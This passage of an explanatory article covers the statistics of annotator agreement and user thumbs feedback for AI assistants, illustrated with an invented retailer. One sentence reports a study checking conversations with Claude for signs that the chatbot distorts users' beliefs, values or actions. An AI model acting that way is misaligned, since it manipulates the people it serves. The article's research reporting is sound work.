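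Krippendorff's alpha drops that last requirement, which makes it useful when people skip answers or leave partway through a project. Its formula starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

When two annotators have both rated every answer, alpha is almost the same as Cohen's kappa. For the mostly good batch, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444. They differ because alpha pools the two annotators' ratings to estimate chance agreement and makes a small correction for the number of ratings, though James calls them mathematically equivalent in this case. Alpha can also give small disagreements on a scale less weight than large ones, as weighted kappa does for two annotators.

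The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between annotators or random error. Suppose Ana scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, while Ben scores them 2, 3 and 4. The ordinary correlation between their scores is 1, because the scores rise together. The version of the intraclass correlation that measures only consistency is also 1, but the version that measures absolute agreement is 0.67, because Ben always scores one point lower. If a paper doesn't name the version it used, readers can't tell whether differences in strictness lowered the result.

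One coefficient can also hide what people disagree about. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. Alpha was a modest 0.47 for five of them. The researchers had left out the sixth, who agreed less with the others, and this was bound to raise alpha a little. In 63% of the five annotators' disagreements, one person had declared a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68. So these annotators mostly agreed on which answer was better, but not on when to call a tie. The retailer could fix that with a rule about ties, but it would be harder to fix if people were choosing opposite winners.

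### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe a kappa value with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". The words come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who needed labels for a worked example about neurologists' diagnoses. They called agreement slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

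The stricter cut-off of 0.8 comes from content analysis, in which researchers code material such as news reports. In his textbook on the subject, Klaus Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold. James notes that not all researchers accept the usual bands, and that conventions differ between coefficients.

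The label for agreement in the mostly good batch depends on the statistic and the standard used. Its kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and too low by Krippendorff's standard, while its AC1 of 0.88 would be "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. With only 100 replies, the kappa is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, which covers four of Landis and Koch's labels. The interval for the mixed batch is narrower, from about 0.68 to 0.92. The mostly good batch has a wider interval because only 15 of its replies received any thumbs down, and those replies provide most of the information about whether the annotators can tell good replies from bad.

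James describes an alternative from earlier research, which is to repeat the annotation and use the result as a benchmark instead of a universal cut-off. The retailer could also consider the consequences of a given level of agreement. A kappa of 0.6 might be enough to compare two assistants over thousands of replies, but not to decide from one annotator's click whether a particular shopper received bad advice.

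Many researchers don't report how much their annotators agreed. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a 2021 review of 135 papers, only 18% of which included an analysis of agreement.

### Agreeing with oneself

Self-agreement measures how often an annotator gives the same reply the same rating on two occasions. If Ana contradicts her own earlier ratings about as often as she contradicts Ben's, their disagreements may be mostly noise. If she nearly always repeats her own ratings but often differs from Ben, they probably have different standards or understand the task differently.

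In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring both agreement between annotators and each annotator's agreement with themselves, but their systematic review found that language researchers rarely report self-agreement. The few recent figures vary with the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found only slightly lower agreement between different people, 62.7%, although the two studies used different answers and scoring rules. People changed the choices they had first marked "slightly better" so often that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

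People were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated how similar two answers were. They rated some of the same pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely. People may find it easier to judge similarity than to choose which answer they prefer.

*Rating Roulette* is the most detailed recent study of self-agreement, but its judges were three language models, not people. Haldar and Hockenmaier had each model judge the same material three times with the same instructions and settings. When the models labelled summaries as faithful or unfaithful to an article, their self-agreement alphas were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. When they chose between two chatbot conversations, the alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times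 for only 61.3% of the conversations.

Switching off the randomness in the models' answers would have made them perfectly consistent. When the researchers tried this on the summaries, the models matched human labels slightly less well than in a typical single random run. The majority verdict of three random runs matched them better. For the steadiest model, balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was 79.2% without randomness, 79.4% for a single random run and 80.6% for the majority.

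These results show that a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. They don't measure how consistent people are, and Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks contain no data on whether their human annotators agree with themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes having people label some comparisons twice as a check on their work, and an employer could tie pay to the result. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass that check perfectly.

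The retailer can check each annotator's consistency with little extra work by adding 50 replies they have already rated to their queue a few weeks later, without marking them as repeats. If the gap is too short, annotators may remember their earlier ratings and appear more consistent than they are.

### What averaging does

One annotator's ratings may be too noisy to rely on, but the average of several is steadier. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 gives the improvement. Suppose one annotator's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, so that 40% of the variation comes from differences between answers that annotators see alike and 60% comes from error. Averaging k annotators leaves the 40% alone and divides the 60% by k:

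reliability of the average = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 / k)

For any single-rater reliability r, this becomes k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

| Annotators per answer | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

Going from one annotator to three adds 0.27, while going from five to ten adds only 0.10. For thumbs ratings, the average is the share of annotators who clicked thumbs up, so four thumbs up from five annotators give an average of 0.8.

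A high reliability may therefore describe a group's combined scores rather than those of its individual members. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored chatbot answers. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967, and the intraclass correlation of their combined scores was 0.996, as the formula predicts. These raters already agreed unusually well, so averaging their scores made little difference to reliability.

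In Li and colleagues' comparison of three rating scales, averaging twelve students' scores made the scales look almost equally reliable. Working backwards from the reliability of those averages gives a single student a reliability of about 0.65 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.57 from 0 to 10 and 0.63 from 0 to 100. The choice of scale might therefore matter more to a retailer that can afford only one annotator per reply than it would seem from the published figures for averaged scores.

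The formula assumes that annotators make errors independently. If they share a mistaken belief, the formula treats the resulting agreement as correct, and averaging their ratings does not remove the error.

### More answers or more raters

Suppose the retailer can pay for 1,000 ratings. It could have one annotator rate each of 1,000 replies, or five annotators rate each of 200. The better choice depends on whether it wants to know about the assistant overall or about particular replies.

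To estimate the assistant's overall thumbs-up rate, one rating per reply is usually better. The estimate is uncertain because replies differ and because annotators make errors. Write Va for the variance between replies, Ve for the variance from error, N for the number of replies and K for the number of annotators per reply. The variance of the overall average is then:

(Va + Ve / K) / N = (K × Va + Ve) / (N × K)

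If the budget fixes the total number of ratings, collecting more ratings per reply (K) means rating fewer replies (N), which increases the standard error. A fifth rating of the same reply reduces the error from rater disagreement, but rating a new reply reduces it just as much and also adds information about the assistant. If the thumbs-up rate is 80% and the reliability of a single rating is 0.40, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 replies rated once each and 2.0 with 200 replies rated five times each.

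*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones when the budget is large enough. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), online workers rated images for $0.004 each, and using one or two raters per image gave the lowest expected error for the amount spent.

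*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) came to a very different conclusion, that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings on more items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) help explain the conflict in *Forest vs Tree*. They used real datasets to simulate human ratings and two models. One model's answers followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's were slightly worse. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that let a statistical test tell the models apart. The table gives results for three of the datasets.

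| Simulated task | Predicting the majority's label | Predicting the full spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

One or two raters per item were best for matching the majority. To predict how opinion would divide, for example that 60% of people would find a comment toxic, the researchers needed many raters per item, because one person's label cannot show a division. One exception was a set of job-related tweets with twelve possible labels, where even predicting the majority worked best with 100 raters per item.

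Korn and Welty (2026), two of the researchers, later summarised the work for a general audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 well-allocated ratings can be enough. The retailer should be careful with this advice, because a thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight replies, too few to represent everything that shoppers ask about. The simulation also introduced the weaker model's errors at random, while a real assistant might fail only on questions about faulty shoes. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other patterns of error or test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

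They also treated the ratings of different items as unrelated, although in practice the same annotators rate many items and bring the same strictness to all of them. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), kept these batches together in its simulation, and the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by majority label rose from 500 to 2,500. The best number of raters per item was still one. So the retailer needs more annotators as well as more replies, because if it hires only two and both are unusually lenient, having them rate thousands of extra replies will not correct for that.

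If each reply gets only one rating, the retailer also can't compare annotators' ratings of the same reply to measure agreement or correct for differences in strictness. It could split its budget of 1,000 ratings by having five annotators all rate the same 80 replies, then dividing another 600 among them so that each of those replies gets one rating. It should use more of the budget for repeated ratings if it has to act on individual replies, or if it has only a few hundred standard replies and has already rated them all.

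### Errors that annotators share

Suppose Ana and Ben rate 100 replies without seeing the retailer's returns policy. Ten replies are rude, and 15 politely promise refunds that the retailer does not give. Both annotators click thumbs down on the 10 rude replies and thumbs up on the other 90. Percent agreement is 100%, and kappa, alpha and AC1 are all 1, even though 15 of the 90 approved replies are false.

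Elangovan and colleagues explain that agreement measures are not designed to detect systematic errors. James warns that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement because everyone follows the same bad rule.

The retailer has to compare the ratings with something outside the group. It could include some replies that its returns department has already checked against the policy, and count how often annotators catch the false ones. *Play Favorites* used a similar check, in which a more experienced team rated 210 of the same answers. The main annotators matched that team 91% of the time on average. But the experienced team had trained on the same guidelines, so both teams could have missed a mistake in them.

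## Why annotators disagree

All disagreements count the same in agreement figures, whatever their cause. Two annotators may rate the same reply differently because one of them missed a mistake, because they interpreted the guidelines or the shopper's question differently, or because they want different things from a support assistant. The retailer can fix some of these problems, but it has to identify the cause first.

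### Reported levels of agreement

When annotators compared answers for early chatbot training datasets, they commonly agreed 60% to 75% of the time. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, take that range from papers published between 2022 and 2024. To check a newer dataset, they asked three PhD students to compare 300 pairs of Chinese answers and choose the better answer in each pair or a tie. Any two of the students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. The students had similar backgrounds, and the answers came from 65 models that ranged from very small to very large, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. These conditions could explain the higher agreement even if annotators haven't become better at the job.

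Agreement looks much lower in the dataset from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. Five annotators compared each chatbot turn with a human one for content and style, and judged whether it was reasonable. All five gave the same score for only about 25% of items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

Unanimity among five people is a strict test, however. Suppose that on every item each annotator independently has a 76% chance of giving one answer and a 24% chance of giving the other. Any two will agree 64% of the time, but all five will agree only 25% of the time. The annotators in this dataset agreed most on turns that were random or that reworded the human turn, where the right score was fairly obvious. That suggests they were paying attention.

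Professionals disagree too. In HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions, physicians judged whether an answer met one written criterion, yes or no. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case, and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians answered yes 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. This puts kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, at a little under 0.4.

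Within a single project, agreement can depend heavily on the quality being judged. Five recent studies of AI and mental health show how much:

- Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had psychiatrists score replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts and psychosis.
- In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), raters judged models' replies day by day as a user's delusions grew.
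- In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts judged emotional support from chatbots.
- In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts judged transcripts of counselling sessions in which an AI also played the client.
- In *MiraMind* (2025), evaluators checked the steps of models' reasoning about mental health.

| Study | Raters | Measure | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
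|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Intraclass correlation | 0.30 (active listening) | 0.09 (making the AI's limits clear) |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | 4 raters | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 (how far the model had recognised the problem) | 0.17 (a flag for referrals) |
| *What Users Cannot See* | 2 experts | Weighted kappa | 0.80 (soothing) | 0.40 (endorsing) |
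| *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* | 8 to 10 experts per transcript | Intraclass correlation | 0.26 (best of four scales) | 0.03 (a fifth scale) |
| *MiraMind* | 2 evaluators | Percent agreement | 92% (sparing use of terminology) | 83% (whether each step was adequate) |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be compared with one another. The 0.03 arose because the simulated clients put up little resistance, which gave the experts few chances to see the skill they were supposed to score. The people who rated replies to delusions often disagreed about a single day but mostly agreed on when a model had started to respond differently. Ratings that look unreliable one at a time may therefore still be good enough to show the retailer when its assistant started to get worse.

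### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagreed in two datasets of answers to requests, most of them from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, either declaring a tie or marking one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers converted the difference between the two answers' scores into a preference. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone had only a slight preference or none.

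Annotators' preferences diverged for 39% of the pairs in MultiPref (weighted kappa 0.27) and 24% in HelpSteer2 (weighted kappa 0.39). Strong disagreements, in which some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories.

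| Cause | What annotators could disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Which of several valid readings to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
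| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether safety is a reason to refuse | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 160% because one disagreement can have several causes. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

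These percentages come from small samples. The researchers developed the categories from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three of them then separately coded another 50 per dataset to measure their agreement. Their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58. With only 50 or 100 pairs, the 38% for verbosity could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They inferred the causes from the requests and answers, so the label "verbosity" means that people could reasonably have disagreed about the length. It doesn't prove that these annotators did. Someone who clicked at random on the two necklace answers could have produced the same label. Having the same annotators judge the pairs again would have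 helped separate random clicks from settled preferences, but the study used existing ratings.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose Ana and Ben are rating a reply that says shoppers have 60 days to return unworn shoes. The returns policy, which they both have in front of them, says 30. Ana clicks thumbs down, but Ben misses the number and clicks thumbs up. If the retailer gives Ben the same reply a few weeks later, he may catch the mistake. If someone points to the sentence, he will almost certainly agree with Ana.

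Random slips should be scattered across the replies, whereas an unclear reply or rule should divide other raters too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) looked for this pattern in political texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three researchers independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies, and 13 language models labelled the same texts under the same instructions. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, two randomly chosen models disagreed on about 8% of the texts that the researchers labelled unanimously and 27% of the texts that divided them. Human carelessness alone can't explain why the models disagreed more often on the texts that divided the researchers, although people probably also make more slips on difficult texts.

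Unclear guidelines can divide careful annotators. If the retailer asks whether a reply is "complete", Ana may think it needs a link to the returns form, while Ben thinks stating the policy is enough. Each would give the reply the same rating next month as they did today, so asking them to rate it again would not reveal the problem. The retailer would have to state whether the link is required and see whether the disagreement goes away.

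Nakamura and colleagues had agreed poorly when deciding whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics, so they wrote clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, Krippendorff's alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the texts twice and from writing the new rules themselves. A stronger test would be to give the old rules to one new group of annotators and the new rules to another.

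Annotators sometimes disagree because the shopper's question is ambiguous. "How long do returns take?" could mean how long the shopper has to send shoes back, which is 30 days, or how long the refund takes, which is five. If the assistant replies, "You have 30 days", one annotator may click thumbs up and another thumbs down, depending on which meaning they assume. Showing them the shopper's previous message, "I posted my shoes on Monday", should make it clear that the question is about the refund.

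HealthBench provides some evidence that missing information contributes to disagreement. A separate group process had sorted the requests by kind of uncertainty. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the request lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that experts didn't know the answer, they split on 13.4%. Medical uncertainty may have added little disagreement because physicians find it easy to agree that an answer should acknowledge it.

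The study compared different requests and did not test whether the physicians would agree once the missing context was added. The kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas tested several other explanations, including medical specialty and the wording of the criteria, and none explained much more.

Finally, Ana and Ben may disagree even when they have the same facts, clear instructions and reading of the question. Ana may think a reply that begins "I'm so sorry to hear that!" is kind, while Ben finds it insincere. If both repeat their ratings weeks later and give the same reasons, the retailer has found a difference of taste. More training might get them to give the same rating, but it would not change what either of them likes.

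Such differences can be serious among professionals. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study scored 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after discussing the scales and practising together for 90 minutes. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for making the AI's limits clear, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4.

The pattern is too regular to come from careless scoring, and the psychiatrists explained it in interviews. The stricter one gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

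A guideline stating whether a reply needs an explicit reminder might well have led the psychiatrists to give similar scores, but they would still have disagreed about what a good reply should contain. So if a new rule raises agreement, that doesn't prove the old disagreement was a misunderstanding. The retailer also has to ask annotators whether they think the new rule is right.

The interviews took place after the scoring and may make the psychiatrists' views look more coherent than they were. The paper interprets the strict psychiatrist's high scores for potential harm as a sign of greater concern. But it also states that 5 was the best score on every scale, which would mean this psychiatrist saw the least harm. In HealthBench, by contrast, differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. The physicians answered yes or no to specific criteria,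 which may have left less room for personal standards.

### Experts' explanations of their own scores

Asking annotators for their reasons has limits, because people may not know exactly how they reach a judgement. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts, three of them researchers in language technology and six from the IT industry. The experts scored AI-generated business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds, their criteria for each quality, and their reasons for some of their scores.

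The researchers then adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert. If the experts had followed the criteria they described, giving the model those criteria should have helped it predict their scores. For seven of the nine experts, the model's predictions were less accurate with the criteria than with background information alone. Lin and colleagues suggest the experts relied partly on experience that is hard to put into words, or described rules they had not used when scoring.

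The model may also be the cause. Two models of a similar size did worse with Nakamura and colleagues' clearer but longer instructions, even though people agreed with each other more. Lin and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to check experts' explanations against their scores, but not good evidence that the explanations were wrong.

They also asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. Those percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how often experts change their minds in general. But Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. When a biopsy showed atypia, a borderline finding, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Some of the disagreement between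 such experts may therefore be noise.

### Error to reduce or information to keep

Some researchers treat disagreement as error and try to remove it before using the ratings. The two evaluators in *MiraMind* discussed their differences until they agreed on a single label for each item. These labels then served as the standard for checking an automatic evaluator.

This approach makes most sense when the question has a correct answer. If the returns period is 30 days and a reply says 60, the retailer gains nothing by recording that one annotator in five approved of it. Disagreement that looks like a difference of opinion may also come from a vague rule or a missing message, as the results on clearer instructions and medical context suggest. A retailer that treated every split as a matter of taste would not fix those problems. It also has to choose one reply to send each shopper.

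Raising agreement does not necessarily improve the ratings. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule such as labelling every unclear text "no" can make labels more consistent but less valid. Having annotators discuss their disagreements carries a similar risk, because the less confident annotator may give in.

Other researchers argue for keeping the disagreement because it is informative. Their case is strongest when people make careful, consistent judgements and still differ, because a single label then misrepresents the group's views.

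Suppose five annotators compare a short reply with a detailed one for each of 100 questions, and all the replies are correct. The same three annotators always prefer the short reply, and the other two always prefer the detailed one. The short reply wins all 100 comparisons by majority vote, so the final record looks unanimous even though 40% of the individual judgements were for the detailed reply. A model trained on that record would learn to be brief every time, even with users who want details. Averages can also mislead. If one annotator gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is 3, a score neither of them chose.

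Zhang and colleagues found that this loss of information affects training and evaluation. Reward models that gave each answer a single score favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every annotator's judgement instead of the majority's did not solve the problem, because the model still gave each answer only one score.

The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict both the average score and how much opinions would vary. On MultiPref, it predicted annotators' preferences as accurately as a standard model, at about 66%. It was also better at recognising strongly divisive pairs of answers. Given one such pair and one on which annotators agreed, it would rank the first as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. It would still miss many of the disagreements.

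Language models that judge answers have a similar problem. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner about as often when annotators diverged (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 requests from another benchmark that their method marked as especially divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the answer that complied. A developer that chose a cautious policy would lose points on all 21, even though many people might agree with that policy.

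Keeping annotators' disagreements also means keeping their mistakes. A split of three to two might mean that 40% of shoppers would dislike the reply, or that two annotators were tired. Simulations by Pandita and colleagues showed that five ratings are also too few to estimate how opinion divides. To keep the information usable, the retailer should store each annotator's rating, along with any reason and repeat rating, because it can't recover these from the majority result. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues needed the original annotations to study them.

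Nakamura and colleagues propose summarizing the ratings as a range, which avoids having to decide every unclear case. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 replies, of which 720 clearly deserve a thumbs up and 180 clearly deserve a thumbs down. For the other 100, careful annotators could defend either thumb. Counting all 100 as bad gives a thumbs-up rate of 72%, and counting them all as good gives 82%. If a rival assistant scores between 60% and 65%, the retailer can prefer its own without settling any of the unclear cases. If the rival scores between 75% and 80%, more ratings of the same kind won't show which assistant is better, and the retailer will have to choose what it wants from those 100 replies.

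## Who clicks the thumbs in a product

Annotators rate every reply in their batch, but users choose whether to rate, and most don't. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant and found 65 explicit dislikes, about one in every 600 sessions. The count excludes likes. All the users had agreed to share their conversations to help improve the product, so they may have been more willing than most to give feedback.

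In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied how 372 professional developers at Google used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%, so the rate depends on whether the company counts replies or conversations. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that users rated 2.5% of the comments from a tool that reviews research papers. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users rated fewer than 2% of the reports from the research assistant Asta.

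Hong and colleagues suggest that rates are low partly because clicking does almost nothing to help users finish what they are doing. Users may also be unable to tell whether an answer is right, which *Feedback by Design* (2026) lists as one barrier to giving feedback.

A few people can also provide most of the clicks. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), 259 students gave 588 likes and dislikes to an AI tool's comments on their essays. 188 of them clicked only once, so the other 71 gave the remaining 400 ratings. If frequent clickers are unusually easy or hard to please, they can shift the overall rate. A company can reduce this problem by averaging each user's ratings before combining them, but the result still leaves out people who never click.

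### How the rate can move while quality stays the same

Suppose 1,000 shoppers use the invented retailer's assistant and 80% of them are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied shoppers and 15% of the dissatisfied ones click a thumb, the retailer gets 40 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. The thumbs-up rate is 57%, although 80% of shoppers are satisfied.

| Satisfied shoppers | Satisfied shoppers who click | Dissatisfied shoppers who click | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Thumbs-up rate |
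|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| 80% | 10% | 15% | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| 80% | 5% | 30% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 70% | 10% | 15% | 70 | 45 | 61% |

The rate could rise to 73% if the assistant started asking "Did that help?" whenever a shopper said thank you. It could fall to 40% if the thumbs-down button started offering a chat with a human, which would give dissatisfied shoppers a reason to click. Neither change affects the quality of the answers. In the last row, the assistant has become worse, but its rate is higher than the original 57%.

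The effect is easier to see in odds:

odds of a thumbs up among clicks = odds that a shopper is satisfied × (click rate of the satisfied / click rate of the dissatisfied)

With 80% satisfied, satisfied shoppers outnumber dissatisfied ones 4 to 1. Dissatisfied shoppers are three times as likely to click, so the ratio among those who click is 4 to 3, which means about 57% of them are satisfied.

An A/B test avoids much of this problem if users of both versions have the same clicking habits, but it can still exaggerate a gain. If a new version satisfies 85% of shoppers instead of 80%, its thumbs-up rate will be 65% instead of 57%, so a gain of five percentage points looks like eight. The comparison fails if the new version changes who clicks, for example by ending more conversations with a friendly goodbye.

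Trends over many months are harder to interpret because the people who give feedback may change. *Who's in Charge?* also examined a year of rated conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The share of conversations with moderate or severe signs appeared to rise, but the study could not rule out a change in who was giving feedback as the reason.

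### Correcting for who clicks

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, propose a statistical correction. Their software groups conversations by topic and counts the conversations, the ratings and the thumbs up in each group. Call the share of satisfied users s, the chance that a satisfied user clicks a, and the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks b. If satisfied users only ever click up and dissatisfied users only ever click down, then:

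thumbs up per conversation = s × a

thumbs down per conversation = (1 − s) × b

The retailer knows the left-hand sides, which are 4% and 3% in the original example, but it has two equations and three unknowns. Satisfaction of 80% with click rates of 5% and 15% fits the data exactly, but so does satisfaction of 50% with click rates of 8% and 6%, or 40% with 10% and 5%. With a million more thumbs, the retailer could measure the 4% and 3% more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which of these explanations is true.

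The correction therefore needs information beyond the thumbs data. Morandi and Viswanathan use a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. They assume that a satisfied user has around a 7% chance of clicking, probably between 4% and 11%, and that a dissatisfied user is about 2.5 times as likely to click, probably between 1.4 and 4.6 times. They make no strong assumption about the share of satisfied users.

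The estimate depends heavily on the assumed relative click rates. If the retailer's dissatisfied shoppers are 2.5 times as likely to click as satisfied ones, the odds of satisfaction are 4/3 × 2.5, so 77% are satisfied. A ratio of 1.4 gives 65%, and a ratio of 4.6 gives 86%. The full model combines this assumption with the other one and shares information between topics.

Morandi and Viswanathan, of Cisco, tested the model on a public collection of AI answers that GPT-4 had scored. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least seven out of ten, as 62.5% did, and simulated users' clicks. In the main test, the raw thumbs-up rate was 26% and the corrected estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Four versions of the model without the informed assumptions about clicking missed the true figure by 22 to 33 percentage points.

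As the researchers varied how much more often dissatisfied users clicked than satisfied ones, the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points and the raw rate by 2.5 to 43. (The abstract gives 25 as the lower figure for the raw rate, but the detailed results show 2.5.) The raw rate was more accurate when both groups were equally likely to click, because the model corrected for a difference that did not exist.

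The simulation favoured the model because simulated satisfied users had a 2% to 12% chance of clicking, depending on the topic, and the model assumed 7%, the middle of that range. The test shows that the correction can work when its assumptions are roughly right, but not that they are right for real users. In the essay tool, 92% of the ratings were likes, which could mean either that the comments were excellent or that satisfied students were more likely to click.

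Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company set the assumptions from its own past thumbs, using the shortcut that about half of its users are satisfied. For the retailer, the shortcut would imply that 8% of satisfied shoppers click and that dissatisfied shoppers are 0.75 times as likely to. Putting these values back into the equations gives a satisfaction rate of 50%, the figure the retailer assumed. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the method is not circular because the ranges around the values are wide. But wide ranges only make the answer less certain, and the retailer still can't learn from the thumbs that the true figure is 80%.

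A small random sample could help more. Suppose annotators who know the returns policy judge 100 randomly chosen conversations, whether or not the shopper clicked, and find 80 of them good. The 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%, a width of 16 points, while the corrected estimates in the simulations typically had an interval about 40 points wide. The sample would measure annotators' opinions of the replies, which may differ from shoppers' opinions, but it would not depend on who clicks.

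### What Meta found in its thumbs

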